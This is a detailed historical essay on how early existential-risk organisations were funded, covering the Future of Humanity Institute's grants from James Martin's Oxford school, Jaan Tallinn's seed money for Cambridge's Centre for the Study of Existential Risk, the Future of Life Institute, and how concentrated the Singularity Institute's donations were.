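FHI received roughly an average share of the school's initial funding. If the school had divided £3 million equally among the fifteen institutes of 2009, each would have received £200,000 before the hub took anything for its own staff. Martin's interest in FHI does not seem to have brought it a larger share. An average grant did go further there than at most of the other institutes, because philosophers cost less than stem-cell laboratories.

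At a payout of 5 per cent, an endowment of about £3.7 million would have given FHI the same £186,000 a year permanently. That is roughly one-sixteenth of what Martin gave in 2005. But an endowment would have committed the school to FHI whatever the institute produced, and few universities would want to make that promise to an untried group in a subject without a track record. FHI had to accept a three-year term to be admitted.

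### Researchers and early projects

FHI spent most of its money on people. Several researchers held the title of James Martin Research Fellow, including Sandberg (Jackson 2007, *Against the Grain*). Sandberg remembers three salaried researchers besides the director, while Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists four who joined in 2006: Sandberg, Rebecca Roache, Nicholas Shackel and Rafaela Hillerbrand. Some of the four may have been part-time or paid from other grants. For about half of the period from 2008 to 2010, Bostrom and Sandberg were the only research staff, because Roache was on maternity leave and a new fellow, Eric Mandelbaum, did not arrive until June 2010. More than 170 people had applied for Mandelbaum's post.

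The Future of Humanity Institute announced four programmes on its first web page. One dealt with global catastrophic risks and included the question "What are the biggest threats to the survival of the human species?" Another covered the long-term effects of technologies such as artificial intelligence and molecular manufacturing. The other two concerned human enhancement. One covered how science might improve people's minds, moods and lifespans, and the other covered the ethics of doing so and public opinion of it.

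Work on human enhancement took up most of FHI's early years. Oxford's part of the EU's ENHANCE project covered cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs, devices or other methods to improve memory, attention or reasoning. FHI shared this work with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which was founded in 2003 and had offices in the same building. Savulescu also directed another of Martin's programmes, on the ethics of the new biosciences. That programme's newsletter, BEP (2006), reported that discussions at its seminars had helped to shape a book Savulescu and Bostrom were preparing, *Human Enhancement*, which came out in 2009.

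A good example of this work is the "reversal test", which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord published in 2006. If someone thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence, the test is to ask whether it would be good to lower it. A person who says no is claiming that the present level is about the best possible, and needs a reason for thinking so. Without one, the objection may be only a preference for the status quo. The argument is not about extinction, but it shows the institute's method of looking for bias in how people reason about subjects they feel strongly about.

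In its first twenty months FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books, with another 32 papers in preparation. That is a lot for four or five people, even if they may have written some of it to satisfy grants. The work on enhancement drew the most attention from other academics. By June 2011, the 22 journal articles that FHI had highlighted from 2008 to 2010 had received 59 citations, 39 of them for one paper on cognitive enhancement.

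### Work on catastrophic risk before 2010

FHI's work on risk was smaller in volume, but some of it lasted. Hillerbrand had come to study decisions under uncertainty, and with Ord and Sandberg she wrote *Probing the Improbable*, on how to interpret very small estimates of very large risks. Physicists had argued that a new particle accelerator had only a minute chance of destroying the planet. The paper's authors pointed out that the argument itself might be wrong. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the safety argument is sound, then

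P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

In an invented example, physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, which is P(*X* | *A*). One such argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and when it does, the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand. The last term is then one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated risk. In that case, more precise physics would hardly help, and independent arguments that are unlikely to fail together would be more useful. According to Sandberg, the paper showed that earlier safety analyses were somewhat flawed and suggested how to make later ones more watertight. It did not find that accelerators were dangerous.

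FHI also tried to bring together people who studied different risks separately. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 book that Bostrom edited with Ćirković, has chapters on threats as different as asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology. The institute held a conference of the same name in Oxford in July 2008. According to the book's reports page, FHI asked participants there to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100, and the results became the institute's first research report. Sandberg considers the conference a milestone in building an academic community around the subject. FHI's paid staff and Oxford address made it easier to invite asteroid and biosecurity specialists to the same event than it would have been for the volunteers of the World Transhumanist Association.

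Another early project concerned whole brain emulation, the hypothetical copying of a brain's working structure into a computer in enough detail for the copy to function as the original did. In May 2007 FHI invited specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing to a two-day workshop. The Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* page describes the task as formidable, but with a well-defined goal that existing trends in technology might eventually reach. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom turned the discussions into a roadmap of the advances in scanning, modelling and computing power that an emulation would need. An ordinary research council would probably not have paid for this in 2007. The roadmap was valuable because it broke a science-fiction idea into questions that specialists could answer, though it is hard to say whether it brought emulation any closer.

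FHI also supported *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that Robin Hanson started in November 2006 and to which Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's co-founder, contributed. The community site LessWrong, built largely around Yudkowsky's writings, grew out of it in 2009. Martin's Oxford school announced LessWrong in its newsletter as a sister to FHI's "popular" blog. The announcement was one of several links between the two patrons' institutions.

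### The challenge of 2009 and 2010

On 12 March 2009, during the financial crisis, Martin promised up to $50 million in matching money. The terms appear in the James Martin 21st Century School's *Spring Newsletter* (2009). Martin would match new gifts to the school one for one if each was at least $1 million and arrived within a year. Half of the matching money would go to the project the donor had chosen and half to the school itself.

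A donor who gave $1 million to a project would therefore bring in another $1 million from Martin, but the project would receive only $500,000 of Martin's money. Goldin said that donors would be contributing to "twice the money", which was correct for the school as a whole but not for the project, which would receive one and a half times the donation. If Martin paid out the full $50 million on these terms, the projects would receive $75 million, including the donors' gifts, and the school would receive $25 million to use as it saw fit, equal to a quarter of the original endowment.

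Thirty donors, among them the financiers George Soros and Adrian Beecroft, filled the match within the year, giving an average of about $1.7 million each. The first gift, about £800,000 for research on cities, was only slightly above the minimum. Martin later admitted that "people thought I was nuts" to launch the match when he did. The school received more than 35 applications and chose 19 projects, according to the James Martin 21st Century School's *Summer Newsletter 2010* (2010). The projects included vaccine design, tidal power, economic modelling and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Fourteen became new institutes or programmes, bringing the school from fifteen units to twenty-nine, and the other five expanded existing work.

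FHI was not one of the winners of Martin's challenge. In its 2010 newsletter, the school marked every new unit and every newly funded project, and FHI had neither mark. According to Timelines Wiki, the challenge greatly increased the capacity of institutes "like FHI", but this is at best indirectly true. The obstacle was probably the minimum gift of $1 million. The largest private donation FHI reported for the year to September 2009 was about £161,000, roughly a quarter of that amount. Thiel's three-for-one offer to MIRI in 2013 had a threshold of $5,000. Martin's terms worked for subjects like vaccines and energy, which already attracted foundations and very rich donors, but provided nothing directly to a subject whose supporters could give thousands, or at most a few hundred thousand.

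Some of the money may still have reached FHI indirectly. The school now had up to $25 million more for its own purposes, and in 2011 it agreed to a much larger grant for work under Bostrom. There is no record linking the grant to the new money, but the school would have found it harder to fund the grant from its original £3 million a year.

### The second grant and the turn to AI

FHI's work on cognitive enhancement was coming to an end around 2010. Sandberg says that academics and the public were still very interested in the ethics of enhancement, but that FHI had come to expect the subject to matter less in the coming years than catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence. In 2009 Bostrom had begun a book about existential risk in general, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book.

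In January 2011 FHI held its Winter Intelligence Conference, where an early manuscript of the book circulated among the participants. One of the speakers was Demis Hassabis, whose newly founded company, DeepMind, later became one of the world's leading AI laboratories. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety, or how to make sure that very capable machines do what people intend. Further conferences followed in Oxford in December 2012 and September 2013. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the keynote at the 2013 conference.

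The second grant came through a new unit, the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which Bostrom also directed. The grant provided £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, and a private donor added £225,000. The grant alone came to about £400,000 a year, more than twice the yearly value of the first. The programme's mission was to study long-range technological change and the "potential social impacts of future transformative technologies", which was broad enough to include a book on superintelligent machines but did not require one.

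The Oxford Martin School's own accounts give different dates for the end of its funding. *The Future of Humanity Institute* dates the end of direct funding to 2012, whereas *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) has the school funding FHI until 2015. The use of a separate programme probably explains the difference. The first grant to the institute itself did end in 2012. After that, the school paid for the programme, whose staff and director overlapped with FHI's, and some of the money or contracts may have lasted into 2015.

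The turn to AI began before the grant. Bostrom had been working on the book since 2009, and the conference took place before any of the new money arrived. The grant let the institute pursue this interest on a larger scale. The programme also produced work that had little to do with existential risk. Carl Frey and Maike Osborne assessed how easily computers could take over each occupation on a long list, and concluded that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Journalists often took the figure as a forecast of unemployment, although it estimated only what machines might become able to do. Measured by academic attention, the study was the programme's greatest success apart from Bostrom's book.

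In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine able to improve its own design might quickly surpass people, and that its goals could be fatal to humanity if its makers had not specified them well beforehand. The Oxford Martin School counts the book among the results of the future technology programme and credits it with helping to "shift the global view of artificial intelligence". As a funder, the School has an interest in praising the bestseller, but public praise from Elon Musk and Bill Gates supports its judgement.

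The book appeared nine years after Martin's gift. If the school had funded FHI for only the initial three years, the grant would have produced many papers on enhancement, an edited volume, a conference and a brain-emulation roadmap. That would have been a respectable return on a small grant, but the work that made FHI famous depended on the extensions.

### What Martin and the school wanted in return

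Most of the school's other institutes studied specific problems such as migration or infectious disease. The school gave FHI the job of looking for long-term issues that cut across those problems, which was close to what Bostrom already wanted to do.

Goldin also expected every institute to explain how its research could change the world outside the university, which Sandberg calls the "so what?" question. The school was willing to pay for work with policymakers if an institute had a good answer. On 21 July 2008, just after the conference on catastrophic risks, FHI and the school's Policy Foresight Programme held a day-long workshop to draw up advice for government. Tickell, the former diplomat who ran the programme, wrote the *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which became FHI's second technical report of the year.

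Between 2008 and 2010 Bostrom and Sandberg advised 23 groups or events, by FHI's count, including the World Economic Forum, the British Home Office and part of the Singapore prime minister's office. *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, Oxford's later submission to the REF, presented the research as evidence of influence in this national assessment, which helps decide how much public money British universities receive. The list of organisations is better evidence that they listened than that they acted differently, and in these years nobody seems to have identified a government decision that FHI changed.

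Neither Martin nor the school appears to have chosen FHI's research questions in any detail. CORDIS had said that institutes would receive money for clearly defined objectives, but FHI's stated objectives were questions broad enough to cover almost any project. In its first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom described "an opportunistic research agenda" under which FHI would work wherever new insights promised the greatest benefit. His staff had no teaching duties. They felt pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise, and outside members of the faculty sat on the panels that appointed new researchers, but these constraints came from the university and other funders.

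The best evidence of the school's tolerance is its response when FHI changed direction around 2010. FHI gave up most of its work on enhancement, its most published and most cited subject, and moved towards research on hypothetical machines. The school could have objected that this was not the original programme, but it more than doubled its funding for FHI.

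## Seed money: Jaan Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Jaan Tallinn gave the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge its seed money, a small first sum for setting up an organisation and seeking larger funds. He paid the centre's early costs, and it had to find the money for research elsewhere. Seed money suits a patron who cannot afford an endowment. Tallinn made tens of millions of dollars from the sale of Skype in 2005, less than the $100 million that James Martin gave to Oxford that year.

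### From Skype to the Singularity Institute

Tallinn had studied physics and run a video-game company before he worked on Kazaa and Skype. After the sale he looked for something new to do. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, in 2007 he came across Eliezer Yudkowsky's online essay "Staring into the Singularity". In it Yudkowsky predicted that human civilisation would end in less than thirty years, when machines overtook human intelligence. Tallinn wrote a program that collected Yudkowsky's writings, more than 1,000 articles and blog posts, and put them in date order on his phone. He spent most of a year reading them.

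Other accounts date the discovery to about 2009. In a 2023 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, Tallinn placed it at the end of his time at Skype and said he had met Yudkowsky almost exactly 14 years earlier, which would be the spring of 2009. He may have read one essay in 2007 and most of the others over the next two years. His concern cannot have begun with his early investment in DeepMind, although Kahn (2020) traces it there in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*. DeepMind did not exist until 2010, and in the edited record of a phone call (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn names the Singularity Institute as the first group to bring the problem to his attention.

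Tallinn was persuaded by an argument the statistician I. J. Good had made in 1965, that machines able to improve their own design could leave people far behind. In Effective Altruism Global's *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat (2018)*, Tallinn says he read Yudkowsky's version of it on *Overcoming Bias*. FHI supported that blog, so Martin's money had some part in recruiting the next patron. The part was probably small, since Yudkowsky had been publishing his ideas online for years without help from Oxford.

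Tallinn e-mailed Yudkowsky, introduced himself as one of Skype's founding engineers and offered to help. Soon afterwards, on a trip to California, he met Yudkowsky in a café in Millbrae, near San Francisco, and they talked for four hours. Tallinn looks for bugs in arguments much as he does in programs, and he found none in Yudkowsky's. He then wrote the Singularity Institute a cheque for $5,000. That was a small sum for a man of his means, but it fits the method he described in 2018. He gave "some seed money" to capable people he met who wanted to reduce existential risk, and gave them more if they stayed and became productive.

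Tallinn thought that his reputation would be more useful than his money. Many people who would not listen to a self-taught theorist might listen to one of the engineers behind Skype, so he began presenting Yudkowsky's arguments to them himself. He also hoped to recruit other rich people, and he raised the idea with Peter Thiel at one of his first meetings on the subject. Tallinn recalls in Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*, a 2020 podcast interview, that Thiel told him there was no point in talking to them. He tried anyway, and says he spoke to "about a thousand billionaires or so" with very little to show for it. The number must be a joke or a loose estimate, because the world had only about a thousand billionaires in 2010, but there is no reason to doubt that he tried and mostly failed.

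### The match with Edwin Evans

Tallinn's first large public gift was a matching pledge, like Thiel's. On 21 December 2010 the Singularity Institute announced that Tallinn and Edwin Evans, the head of a mobile app start-up, would match all donations dollar for dollar until 20 January 2011, up to $125,000. Evans was a longtime supporter of the institute and Tallinn a more recent donor. MIRI later reported that others gave the full $125,000, so the drive raised $250,000. The announcement did not give each man's share. If they split the cost equally, Tallinn paid $62,500, more than twelve times his first cheque.

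The offer Thiel had made at his "Breakthrough Philanthropy" event ran until New Year's Day, so it overlapped with the drive for a few days. A guest at the event who gave the institute $1,000 at the end of December could have brought in $1,000 from Thiel and, if the institute counted the gift under both offers, another $1,000 from Tallinn and Evans.

MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) quotes Tallinn as saying that he had found no organisation "on my side of the planet" that took the problem as seriously as MIRI did, so he was following the institute from ten time zones away. FHI was only two time zones from Estonia, but in 2010 it was still best known for work on human enhancement. Tallinn's statement helps to explain why he co-founded a second European institute less than two years later.

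### A taxi in Copenhagen

In the summer of 2011 Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Huw Price, a philosopher who was about to take up a professorship at Cambridge. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalls asking Tallinn what he was working on. Tallinn replied that he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving artificial intelligence as from heart disease or cancer. Each of those diseases causes a little under a quarter of deaths in the United States, so the remark, taken literally, implies a risk of more than 20 per cent. Tallinn later said he was not always so pessimistic.

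Price already knew of Good's argument, but he was struck that somebody with "their feet so firmly on the ground in the software business" regarded it as urgent and was spending much of his time trying to do something about it. Tallinn had hoped his reputation would have this effect. He has since told the story a little more strongly than Price did, saying that Price had heard the arguments many times and took them seriously only because of who was making them. In his essay, Price describes himself as intrigued and impressed, but still without a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi. He thought it was reason enough for concern that nobody had good grounds for confidence that people would come through the arrival of smarter machines "in reasonable shape".

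At Cambridge, Price already knew Martin Rees, then Master of Trinity College and a former president of the Royal Society. Rees had been warning about dangerous technologies since *Our Final Century* in 2003, though he worried mostly about biotechnology. Price decided he could be "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and their circles, and he brought Tallinn to dinner at Trinity. Several of Price's colleagues queued to shake Tallinn's hand because they had used Skype to keep in touch with grandchildren abroad.

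### A centre without premises

The University of Cambridge announced the project in November 2012, writing that a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer had "come together to propose a new centre". At that point the centre had no premises or long-term funding.

The founders defined existential risks more narrowly than Bostrom had, as those that arise from human technology, or, in Price's words, the ones that are "our fault". Asteroids and volcanoes could also wipe out humanity, but Price considered those dangers better studied and probably smaller. The university's announcement mentioned biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence.

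They chose a famous university mainly to make the research more respectable. Price admitted that some of the ideas sounded like science fiction, and argued that this was itself dangerous, because a real risk might go unstudied if serious researchers were embarrassed to work on it. Asked in Technologist's *Life after Skype* why he was paying for the research, Tallinn said that the first goal was "to bring more respectability to these issues".

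Announcing CSER before it existed brought wide news coverage, and within nine months the physicist Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers had joined its advisory board. Well-known advisers cost almost nothing and make an application look safer to a funder. But CSER had a public profile long before it had any research, and supporters soon began asking what had happened to the centre.

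### What Tallinn's gift paid for

By August 2013, the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), a Cambridge institute, had agreed to host CSER and provide logistical support. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy offered to help introduce CSER to policymakers.

Tallinn's gift got CSER started by paying for a lecture series, workshops, public outreach, and staff time to write grant applications and look for donors. The three founders gave one public lecture together, on how to survive the century, which the University of Cambridge advertised as free.

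The gift also paid for part of the working time of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former genomics researcher and a manager at FHI. In an arrangement academics call a buyout, CSER paid FHI for this time, and FHI used the money to hire part-time staff who took over some of his duties and helped with CSER's work. He became acting manager of CSER for the next six to twelve months, under the founders' guidance.

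The arrangement suited CSER, which risked running out of money within a year. It got a manager who already knew the field without having to persuade anyone to leave a secure job. FHI gave up some of a key staff member's time to help a centre that might later compete with it for grants. But FHI regarded creating CSER as one of its highest priorities, and Price had contacted it soon after the announcement to suggest joint applications.

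Neither CSER nor the University of Cambridge seems to have published the size of Tallinn's gift. A page from the university's fundraising office, *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, calls it "a generous donation". The best figure comes from Popular Science, which reported in 2018 that Tallinn had co-founded the centre "with an initial outlay of close to $200,000". The writer had spent several days with Tallinn and may have had the number from him, but it is a round figure reported six years later and could cover one payment or several.

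If the figure is about right, the gift was worth roughly £125,000 at the exchange rate of the time. This was about two-thirds of what the Oxford school paid FHI in an average year under its first grant, and one five-hundredth of Martin's endowment. It was enough for events and part-time staff, but would not have paid a small team of researchers for long.

### The European bid

CSER submitted its first large application in January 2013, seven months before it had a host or an acting manager. It asked the European Research Council (ERC), which funds ambitious academic research with EU money, to pay for a project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". FHI helped prepare the bid. Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta were to lead the project. Dasgupta was an expert on how to weigh the interests of future generations, and he brought a respected body of economic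 theory that the study of existential risk still lacked.

A successful bid would have paid for a large five-year research programme, CSER's first. The application passed the first two rounds, and in August 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh expected to hire a full team the following spring if it succeeded. The ERC rejected it in the final round. CSER said the assessors had ranked the proposal highly.

The result is still evidence of how ordinary funders regarded existential risk. Sandberg's account of FHI's early years suggests that a committee would have dismissed the subject as too strange and too hard to place in a discipline. In 2013 a public funder advanced an application with "existential risk" in its title to the last round. Rees and Dasgupta were among the most eminent academics in Britain, so the assessors may have been responding partly to the applicants. Nobody had put together a team like that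 in 2005. But the subject alone was evidently no longer enough to get an application rejected early.

The rejection left CSER without research money, so it had to extend the seed stage. Two new donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, added to Tallinn's gift, apparently in early 2014. Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do the most good with their careers. Elenowitz ran Golden Seeds, a New York group that invests in start-ups, and had previously worked with Cambridge's fundraising office. Their money was meant to fund another year of workshops, lectures, grant-writing, fundraising, media work and building a network of researchers, but no research posts.

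The usual weakness of seed money is that it may run out before the recipient finds a larger funder, since large funders may take a year to decide and then say no. If CSER had relied on Tallinn's gift alone and he had refused to add to it, the centre might have closed with only a list of famous advisers. It avoided this partly because other individuals were willing to give once Tallinn had, although he had failed to persuade the billionaires.

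### The first research posts

The centre's fundraising began to succeed in late 2014 and early 2015. On 22 March 2015 CSER (2015) advertised up to four full-time posts for postdoctoral researchers on a project called "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk". One part of the project, with Dasgupta, was on the ethics and evaluation of such risks, and another was on horizon-scanning, the search for early signs of new dangers. *Postdoctoral researcher*, CSER's advertisement for the ethics post, gives a project length of two years and a starting date of autumn 2015.

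The title was very close to that of the failed European bid, and Dasgupta was involved in both. CSER had probably reused some of the work from the bid. It had also replaced "existential risk" with "extreme technological risk", a phrase that covers disasters short of extinction and sounds less apocalyptic. There is no direct evidence that the founders chose the phrase to please funders, but it would have made the project easier for a committee to approve.

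The posts give a rough idea of how much the centre had raised. A postdoctoral researcher at Cambridge then cost something like £40,000 a year in salary, pension and tax, so four of them for two years would have cost

4 × 2 × £40,000 = £320,000,

before any charge for offices and administration. That is about two and a half times Tallinn's reported gift.

In October 2015 the centre advertised four more posts, to begin in January 2016 or soon after. According to CSER's *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015), the new researchers would join a team developing a general method for managing extreme technological risk. The wording suggests the posts belonged to "Managing Extreme Technological Risk", a project that the Templeton World Charity Foundation supported. The investor John Templeton set up the foundation, a professional grant-maker that was one of the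 first of any size to fund work in this field. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* says the project team hoped to reduce the risk of "our species being wiped out by its own technological success". The foundation also supported Price's work on the project, according to the Berggruen Institute's short biography, *Huw Price*.

By then Ó hÉigeartaigh, now CSER's executive director, hoped to have nine or ten postdoctoral researchers within a year. *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's submission to the national research assessment, gives start dates for some of the staff. Ó hÉigeartaigh moved to the university's payroll in April 2015, and Shahar Avin, the first of the new researchers on the list, arrived in September. Three more followed between January and June 2016. The list covers only staff whose work the philosophy faculty submitted, so somebody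 else may have started a little before Avin, but the advertisements also suggest that the first researchers started in autumn 2015.

CSER therefore had no full-time researchers until almost three years after it was announced. FHI had opened within months of Martin's gift because the school could pay its staff immediately. But CSER had several funders by the time its research began, so Tallinn did not have to pay for it all himself.

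It is hard to say how much of this the seed money achieved. The professors' names surely helped to win the grants, and they cost nothing. But Price and Rees had other jobs, and applications on this scale take months of drafting, budgeting and correspondence. Tallinn's gift paid for somebody to do that work at a time when few other funders would have, since most grants pay for specific research, not for applying for more grants.

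### What each founder brought

Tallinn supplied the money and also lent the subject some credibility. He had no academic post and no reputation in philosophy or science, but he had built software that millions of people relied on, so he was harder to dismiss as a crank when he talked about dangerous machines.

Rees had more scientific standing than either of the others. He also had political experience as a member of the House of Lords, and Tallinn has described with admiration how carefully Rees balances the "craziness" of the message against how people will perceive it. With Rees involved, a Cambridge biologist or a civil servant could accept an invitation from CSER without worrying much about how it looked.

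Price's contribution is the easiest to overlook. He made the introduction and approached FHI about joint funding. As a professor, he could also lead applications for research grants, which Tallinn, an Estonian entrepreneur, could not have done. He was the only one of the three who had recently come to Cambridge for a new job and had some freedom to decide what to do in it. He later became the centre's academic director.

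Rees had held some of these advantages for years. He became Master of Trinity in 2004, but no centre resulted until Tallinn and Price got involved. Tallinn had been giving to the Singularity Institute since 2009, but his money had not given it a university's standing. His gift of about $200,000 achieved a lot at Cambridge because Rees and Price had already spent decades acquiring the academic standing that it could not buy.

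Rees's main concern was biotechnology and Tallinn's was artificial intelligence. Price had come to the subject through AI but claimed no great expertise in it. Tallinn told Popular Science in 2018 that the other risks CSER studied were "really just gateway drugs", meaning that a familiar danger might draw people in and lead them on to AI. The founders could still agree on a centre that covered all of these risks, and a broad remit also gave it more funders to approach.

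### The Future of Life Institute

In March 2014, while CSER was still looking for research money, Tallinn helped to found the Future of Life Institute in the Boston area. Its other founders were Meia Chita-Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its purpose was to reduce existential risks from technology, above all from advanced AI.

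Tallinn told The Cognitive Revolution that both organisations grew out of his habit of presenting Yudkowsky's arguments to people with more conventional careers. Tegmark, in Boston, seems to have needed less persuading, since Tallinn thought he was already "very primed" for the arguments. The institute opened that year with a panel discussion at MIT on the benefits and risks of future technology. The actor Alan Alda chaired it, and the speakers included Tallinn, the Nobel prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek and George Church, who was also a CSER adviser.

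The new institute cost less to start than CSER because volunteers ran it and it did not try to employ its own academics. Cambridge's submission to the research assessment lists the institute among the organisations that CSER influenced and cites a testimonial from the institute's president. The claim of influence is credible, but Tallinn was a founder of both organisations and may have brought many of the ideas to the institute himself.

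In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, about fifty times what Tallinn had reportedly spent on CSER. The institute used the money to start a programme of research grants, which awarded $7 million to 37 projects in its first round. Tallinn says that Musk became interested in existential risk "completely independently of me", but Tallinn had helped to set up the institute less than a year before Musk's donation.

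## Concentration: how much of the money came from a few people

People usually link each patron with one institution, but the share of its money that he gave varied widely. CSER's patron paid for nearly all of it at first. FHI received roughly 60 per cent of its early money from Martin's Oxford school. Thiel was the Singularity Institute's largest donor, but he gave only about a quarter of its donations between 2006 and 2014.

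Concentration here means the share of an institution's income that comes from its largest givers. If the income is *I* and the gifts, from the largest down, are *g*₁, *g*₂, *g*₃ and so on, the share of the top *n* givers is

*C*ₙ = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) ÷ *I*.

It helps to compare the share of income from the top *n* donors at more than one value of *n*. Two charities may each get a third of their income from their largest donor. But if the top three donors give 100 per cent of the income at one and 40 per cent at the other, the first has only three donors and the second probably has many.

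### The Singularity Institute year by year

From 2010 onwards, ProPublica's tax data separate donations from other income. For some earlier years, only total income is available, which includes money from the Singularity Summit.

| Year | Donations | Total income | Thiel's known gift | His share of donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | at least $323,000 | no figure | $125,000 | at most 39% |
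| 2008 | no figure | about $426,000 | no figure | unknown |
| 2009 | no figure | about $632,000 | no figure | unknown |
| 2010 | $756,002 | $914,898 | $250,000 | 33% |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $946,356 | no figure | unknown |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $1,633,946 | no figure | unknown |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,722,383 | $250,000 | 19% |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $1,127,845 | no figure | unknown |

(Donations exceeded total income in 2014 because MIRI lost $129,329 on the sale of assets. It accepted cryptocurrency, so some of this may have lost value before MIRI sold it.)

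The institute was so small before 2006 that almost any large gift would have made up most of its income. It had about $32,000 left at the end of 2004, and Thiel's first match of $100,000 was about three times that much.

For 2007, the large donors' names are known as well as the amounts, because the institute's 2009 tax return gave details of large gifts from several previous years. According to *SIAI—An Examination*, Thiel, Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell together gave $323,000, which was most of the money donated in 2007. If "most" means more than half, total donations were less than $646,000 and Thiel's share was between 19 and 39 per cent. The institute therefore depended much more on the top three donors together than on Thiel alone, who gave only $2,000 more than Zahra.

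The 2010 figure comes from rough estimates the staff gave Karnofsky, which would put Thiel's share of income between 36 and 50 per cent. The tax return shows that the staff guessed the total too low, and that Thiel's gift was 33 per cent of donations for 2010 and 27 per cent of all income. These percentages are also approximate, because the staff were speaking in February 2011 and some of the $250,000 may have arrived that January.

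The 2013 drive reached its cap in late December, so MIRI may have booked part of Thiel's $250,000 match in 2014. This makes little difference to the calculation. The match would be 19 per cent of donations if booked entirely in 2013, 20 per cent if booked entirely in 2014, and a smaller share of each year's donations if split between them.

Thiel did not give more than everyone else combined in 2007, 2010 or 2013, although some critics at the time guessed that he gave more than half of the money. He may have come close in 2006, when his first match brought in exactly half of the money from the drive, but there is no total for that year.

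### What the lifetime totals can show

MIRI credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 in lifetime donations. Thiel's known gifts from 2006, 2007, 2010 and 2013 add up to between $725,000 and $850,000, depending on whether he paid the rest of his 2007 pledge. About half of the total came in gifts that are not in the table. If he spread these evenly over 2008, 2009, 2011, 2012 and 2014, he gave between $155,000 and $180,000 a year, which would be about a quarter of all donations in 2011.

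Thiel's total is undated, but it is a good measure of early giving. In November 2021 MIRI divided its donors into recent and past, counting as recent anyone who had given at least $500 since the start of 2015. It listed the Thiel Foundation as a past donor, with the same total of $1,627,000. If MIRI sorted its list correctly, practically all of that money arrived before 2015.

Thiel's $1,627,000 was an estimated 23 to 25 per cent of donations from 2006 to 2014. Donations from 2010 to 2014 came to $4.99 million, and the incomplete figures for 2006 to 2009 suggest another $1.4 million to $2.1 million, for a total of $6.4 million to $7.1 million. Even if Thiel had given all his money after 2009, it would have been only about a third of the donations in those five years.

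Tallinn's total includes substantial gifts made after 2014. MIRI credited him with $1,085,447 in November 2021 and $1,631,447 in April 2026, so he gave $546,000, a third of the total, between those dates. He also gave an unknown part of the rest between 2015 and 2021. The 2026 total is within $5,000 of Thiel's, but that does not mean the two men were equally important to the early institute.

Tallinn's documented gifts up to 2014 are much smaller: his first cheque for $5,000, his share of the $125,000 match with Edwin Evans, and his share of a $200,000 match in the summer of 2014. *MIRI's 2014 Summer Matching Challenge* (2014) names Tallinn, Evans and Rick Schwall as the backers of the second match. If the backers split each match equally, Tallinn's three gifts come to about $134,000. Even if he had paid for both matches alone, the total would be $330,000. He may have made other gifts in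 those years, but there is no good reason to credit him with a million dollars of early support.

Matching may also cause some money to be counted twice. MIRI says that its totals for recent donors include "matching funds leveraged". It does not explain the phrase, which probably means that donors get credit for money their gifts drew from somebody else. If one donor gave $5,000 and another matched it, the first donor's total could be $10,000, while the second donor's total would include the same matching $5,000. Adding the two entries would give $15,000, although MIRI had received only $10,000. The note does not appear above the list of past donors, so it may not affect Thiel's figure.

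The lists also leave out people who do not want recognition. Zahra is on neither, although his 2007 gift alone was 25 times the $5,000 needed to qualify. He was the second-largest donor that year, but someone using MIRI's lists without the old tax return would not know about him.

### Smaller donors

Several people gave the institute less than Thiel in its early years but became major donors over time. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists donors who have given at least $500,000, including Jed McCaleb, a developer of the Ripple and Stellar payment systems ($773,137 by April 2026); Loren Merritt, who worked on the video-compression software x264 ($750,000); Evans ($639,196); and Schwall ($573,730). These totals include later gifts, such as $100,000 from Schwall and about $75,000 from Evans after November 2021. The lists do not show how much any of the four had given by 2014.

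Most of the other donors whose backgrounds are easy to trace were readers of Yudkowsky's websites. LessWrong had received more than a million unique visitors by the end of 2010, and some of them took a close interest in the institute's work and finances. One of them, an outsider, wrote *SIAI—An Examination*. Commenters call the author Brandon, and MIRI's list includes a Brandon Reinhart with $50,050, so the author seems to have decided to donate.

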